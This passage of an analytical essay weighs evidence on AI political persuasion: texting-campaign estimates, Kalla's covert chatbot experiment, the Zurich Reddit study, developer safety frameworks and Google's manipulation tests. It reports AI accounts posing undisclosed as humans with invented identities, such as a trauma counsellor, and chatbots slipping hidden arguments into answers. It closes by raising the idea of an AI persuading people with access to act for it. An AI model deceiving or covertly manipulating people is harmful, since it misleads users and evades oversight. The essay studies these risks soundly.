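On these assumptions, texting a million people changes about 53 votes. The 2000 presidential election was decided by 537 votes in Florida, and changing even that many votes would take about ten million texts.

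More favourable assumptions give a much larger number. Suppose that 10% of recipients engage, the effect is 7 points (as it was for the Conservative leader in Canada), half of it lasts, and everyone votes accordingly. A million texts would then change 3,500 votes, which could decide a close state race. But this estimate generously counts anyone who replies at all as having had a full persuasive conversation.

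Ben Tappin, one of the researchers behind the British experiments on political opinions, argues that exposure varies more than persuasiveness. The figures here fit that. The before-and-after changes in stated vote choice ranged from about 1.4 points in the US to 7 in Canada, a fivefold difference. Engagement ranged from about 0.2% to 10%, a fiftyfold difference, although some of that comes from different definitions of engagement. A campaign with a low reply rate may therefore gain more by getting more people to reply than by using a more persuasive model.

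The formula treats the steps as independent, which they probably aren't. People who answer a candidate's text may mostly be supporters already. The conversation might mobilise some of them, but they already prefer that candidate. The other side's supporters moved most in the experiments by Rand and his co-authors, who expect that getting them to talk will be a major challenge. If few of them reply, even the estimate of 53 votes is too high.

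### The case that little persuasion happens in real life

Some researchers were sceptical before these experiments. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people check what they hear against their existing beliefs and their trust in the source, so most attempts at mass persuasion fail. Simon, Altay and Mercier reasoned similarly in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown, partly because false content was already plentiful and its influence was limited by how many people wanted it.

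The AI experiments don't refute this view, because Mercier also holds that people respond to good arguments when they hear them, and participants did respond to facts. The disagreement is mainly about how often voters will listen to a campaign's chatbot and trust it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that the models can persuade but argues that turning this ability into real influence may be harder. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend to the wider world, but stresses that AI's persuasive ability is hard to measure.

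Tadepalli goes further and says that success in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. Besides the low response to AI texting, he gives these reasons:

- **Ads:** campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly.
- **Polls:** if the ads had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.
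- **Foreign influence operations:** OpenAI's first report on the subject covered five operations that used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

The response rates are his best evidence, because they measure exposure directly. The election results are much weaker evidence. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and a four-point polling error could easily hide an effect of half a point. The ads also used AI to produce a conventional message, whereas the experiments tested conversations. The influence operations support his view that exposure is the obstacle, since hardly any real people saw their posts.

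### What the 2024 post-mortems could detect

Reviews of the 2024 elections were similarly reassuring. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and European Parliament elections, but no evidence that AI had measurably changed a result. When they later studied the US election, they said evidence was lacking partly because there was too little data on how such content affects voters.

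In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no deceptive intent in half of the known cases they examined. They argued that people could have made content similar to the deceptive deepfakes cheaply without AI.

These reviews are good evidence against the fear that fake videos would overwhelm the 2024 elections. They provide little evidence about chatbots that argue with voters, because they mostly studied images, audio and video that people could find in public, and private text conversations leave no viral posts to count. The reviews also predate the AI texting of 2026. Bode and Groome (2026) still describe AI's effectiveness as an open question in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, their summary of a meeting of researchers just before the midterms.

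Even a large field experiment could miss effects of the size in the worked example. Suppose a campaign texted a random half of a million voters, and researchers could see every ballot. With support near 50%, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. An effect of 53 changed votes per million people texted is about 0.005 points, nearly forty times smaller than that margin. Under the favourable assumptions, the effect would be 0.35 points, which an experiment of that size would probably detect.

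## Covert persuasion in the field, and how AI developers judge the risk

Most people ignore texts from political campaigns, but many of them already ask chatbots about recipes, homework and the news. Whoever controls one of those chatbots could slip political arguments into its answers without first having to get anyone to talk about politics.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Kalla tested covert persuasion in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people, published in November 2026. One randomly chosen group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view of it without disclosing this. A control group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

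Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The hidden effect may really be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions could cut that to about 0.05 if those opinions predict the later ones well. Either way, the experiment makes a hidden effect anywhere near 0.36 very unlikely.

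Kalla treats this gap as support for the exposure argument, but the average effect combines two things:

average effect = share of people for whom the topic came up × effect on those people

If the hidden arguments worked as well as the open conversation whenever people met them, an average of 0.034 would mean that the topic came up for only about 9% of participants (0.034 ÷ 0.36). If the topic came up for everyone, the hidden arguments were about a tenth as strong as the open ones. In the first case, a subject that people often ask about, such as a coming election, could produce a much larger effect. In the second, choosing such a subject would make little difference. We can't tell from a study of one economic policy how other subjects would turn out.

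Timing also affects the comparison, because opinions measured just after an open conversation would include some change that soon fades. If the effect of 0.36 faded as fast as effects did in the British experiments on political opinions, it would shrink to about 0.14 in a month, which is still four times the hidden effect.

The 1-point effect is an average over everyone who had the altered chatbot, including people who never raised the topic, while the 21-point effect applies only to people who had the open conversation. If 1% of the people a campaign contacts engage with its chatbot, as in the Wisconsin texting campaign, a 21-point effect on them averages about 0.2 points across everyone contacted. A company that secretly altered a popular chatbot might therefore shift more opinions than a campaign that openly asked people to talk.

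That comparison probably overstates the effect on votes. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, so it could move people on both sides, while a company pushing everyone the same way could convert only those who started out opposed. The study also measured attitudes towards a policy, and if people whose views shift this slightly are less likely to act on the change, the effect on votes would be smaller still.

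### When voters ask the questions

Many voters now start conversations with chatbots about elections. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information just before the 2026 midterms, and that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. It also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. That is roughly a fifth of adults, though most of their searches presumably have nothing to do with elections.

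Unlike the participants in Kalla's experiment, someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for wants advice. They may not think of the answer as persuasion. Reaching the voter is not an obstacle, since the voter started the conversation. It is less clear whether the advice changes votes, because people who ask may be undecided or may just want to hear that their choice is sensible.

False information about voting could also change what people do without changing their attitudes. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot may fail to vote but still like the same candidate just as much. An experiment that measured only candidate preference would record no effect.

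### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

An earlier field experiment found much more persuasion. It took place on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that joined these arguments with AI-written comments and didn't disclose the use of AI.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B. Personalised replies came from the same models and also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other AI models had guessed from the person's posting history. The third kind came from GPT-4o, further trained on comments that had succeeded on the forum. For each reply, the system produced sixteen candidates, ranked them with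 an AI judge, and posted the top-ranked one after a random delay.

The researchers measured success in *deltas*, the symbols (∆) that an original poster gives to commenters who have changed or seriously challenged their view. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every thirteen comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The AI comments were reportedly three to six times more persuasive than those by humans, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

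The comparison with human commenters is weaker than it appears from the figure. All three experimental versions were AI, so posts were not randomly assigned to human or AI replies. Human commenters choose which threads to answer, and many quickly write a sentence or two. The AI comments had a median length of 226 words, and each was chosen over fifteen alternatives. A forum regular who put in as much effort might do nearly as well.

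The AI also lied about itself. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. In 43%, the AI took on an identity, and in 65% it claimed authority from personal experience, which it could not have had. A story from a supposed trauma counsellor may persuade people because they believe a trauma counsellor wrote it. The released comments aren't labelled by version, so outsiders can't work out how much the personalisation or the invented identities contributed. A system that disclosed that it was an AI couldn't use those identities, and might earn fewer deltas.

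#### Why the researchers did not publish

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Users had not consented, and many were furious. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts. It also took formal legal steps against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

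The university first stood by its approval of the study but indicated that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later said it would review how it assesses such studies and that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), circulated without their names.

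The draft presents the work as a response to warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. The moderators disputed that the experiment was necessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had used data from the same forum in research without experimenting on people without their consent, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

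#### What a delta is evidence of

The Zurich experiment's results are hard to explain as politeness towards a researcher, a common concern about survey experiments. Nobody paid the users or told them they were in a study, and the AI had to compete with human commenters in a real discussion.

People who post on r/changemyview ask strangers to contradict them and expect to read the replies, so getting them to read a counterargument is mostly not a problem. They are probably also unusually willing to change their minds. Kalla's participants hadn't asked for a counterargument, which may be one reason the hidden chatbot moved them so little. The two results can't be compared directly, though, because the r/changemyview study counts deltas, while Kalla's averages attitudes across all participants.

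Users award deltas publicly, but doing so takes a few seconds and records a stated change of mind. A delta can also mean that an argument challenged someone's view without overturning it. The experiment doesn't show whether any of those 137 deltas led to a different vote or donation, or whether the new views lasted.

### Do AI developers treat persuasion as a severe risk?

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The companies have disagreed about whether to include persuasion.

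A new threshold for "harmful manipulation" was one of the main changes Google made to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and it remains in the April 2026 version (Google, 2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in particular high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

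This definition requires changes in behaviour as well as belief, so opinion ratings alone shouldn't be enough to meet it. It also requires severe harm, which depends on how many people the model reaches and what they then do. But Google gives no figure for how much behaviour has to change, or among how many people. It uses early-warning tests and "alert thresholds", which can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. If a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the full threshold. It may then plan safeguards, or move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from dangerous.

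A model that reached the full threshold would need a safety case, a documented argument that its risks are acceptable, before Google released it. But Google recommends only moderately strong security for the model itself. It reasons that stronger measures aren't justified because harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. It also labels the threshold "exploratory" because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

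OpenAI moved in the other direction, removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI said it removed the category because the framework was for a specific class of severe harms and persuasion didn't meet the criteria. It said it would instead deal with the problem through usage policies, which prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, and by investigating misuse.

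In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could pose risks but set no threshold for persuasion, because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood.

The field evidence gives some support to the view that persuasion is a slow risk. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of hidden arguments barely changed people's opinions, and a society has time to respond to something that takes months. But a slow harm is also easier to miss. Users would be unlikely to notice a 1-point shift in opinion, and pollsters couldn't distinguish it from noise in an ordinary poll.

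Usage policies are weak in a different way because they depend on a company noticing when someone breaks them. Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's policies require people to disclose when users are dealing with an automated system. The Zurich researchers used GPT-4o in undisclosed accounts for four months, and the public learned of it because the researchers told the moderators. People running a covert political campaign would be unlikely to tell them.

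### Testing a model for manipulation

The study by Akbulut and colleagues shows how a developer might collect evidence for such a threshold. It describes the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro. Asked what Google was doing about the danger, a Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

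Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine. Manipulation bypasses their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Simon makes much the same distinction and warns that people often confuse the two. By this standard, the invented identities on Reddit were manipulative even when the arguments that came with them were sound.

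In nine experiments, the team gave two versions of Gemini the same kind of hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told one version to use manipulative tactics. They gave the other no such instruction and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Participants exchanged at least five turns with the model.

In the policy conversations, another AI model checked each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented urgency and turning people against an out-group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs about policy and making them willing to sign a petition.

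So more than tripling the number of manipulative replies did not detectably increase the effect on these policy outcomes. The instructions did sometimes matter in the other two domains. The manipulative version reversed more preferences between supplements and strengthened more people's existing beliefs about investments.

A developer therefore can't estimate a model's influence by counting its manipulative phrases, and removing those phrases wouldn't make the model unpersuasive. Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. This doesn't show that the appeals backfired, because the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

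Indian participants were less likely than British and American ones to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health, but more likely to agree to the follow-up actions and to give up bonus money. Belief change alone would have wrongly suggested that Indian participants were less likely to act. However, these comparisons pool the AI conversations with the comparison group's flip cards, so they may mainly reflect how willing people in each country already were to sign or pay.

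#### From small acts to severe harm

The comparison group suits Google's threshold, which is based on how much harm AI adds to what people could do without it. One-sided cards are a fairer stand-in for ordinary propaganda than no message. The cards may still be weaker than a skilled campaigner or a good video, in which case the tests would overstate what AI adds. Chen and colleagues found no advantage for a chatbot over real campaign ads.

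It's much harder to infer severe harm from these outcomes. Participants risked a few pounds or dollars at most, and ethics rules prevent researchers from having a model try to ruin someone's finances. Akbulut and colleagues accept this limit but argue that small harms to individuals might still add up across a society, and they measured low-level outcomes as an indicator of that risk. The indicator is useful only if people who give up part of a bonus in an experiment resemble those who would make a costly mistake outside it, which no experiment has established.

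The experiments also leave out exposure, and severe harm on the scale Google describes would depend heavily on it. A test that included exposure would look more like Kalla's experiment and would measure actions as well as attitudes.

Google DeepMind (2026) links the Akbulut study to its exploratory threshold, but experts inside the company must still interpret the results. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That criticism applies to all the risks Google covers, but especially to manipulation, which has no agreed measure of severe harm. Google's framework provides for outside experts "as needed", and the company says it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unaddressed risk to public safety. Neither gives outsiders a figure they could use to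 check Google's decision.

Google's threshold also covers only *misuse*, meaning people who use a model to manipulate others. Tadepalli raises the possibility that an AI that couldn't yet act in the world by itself might persuade people to act for it. It would need to persuade only a few people with the right access, so the low reply rates that limit a campaign would offer much less protection.
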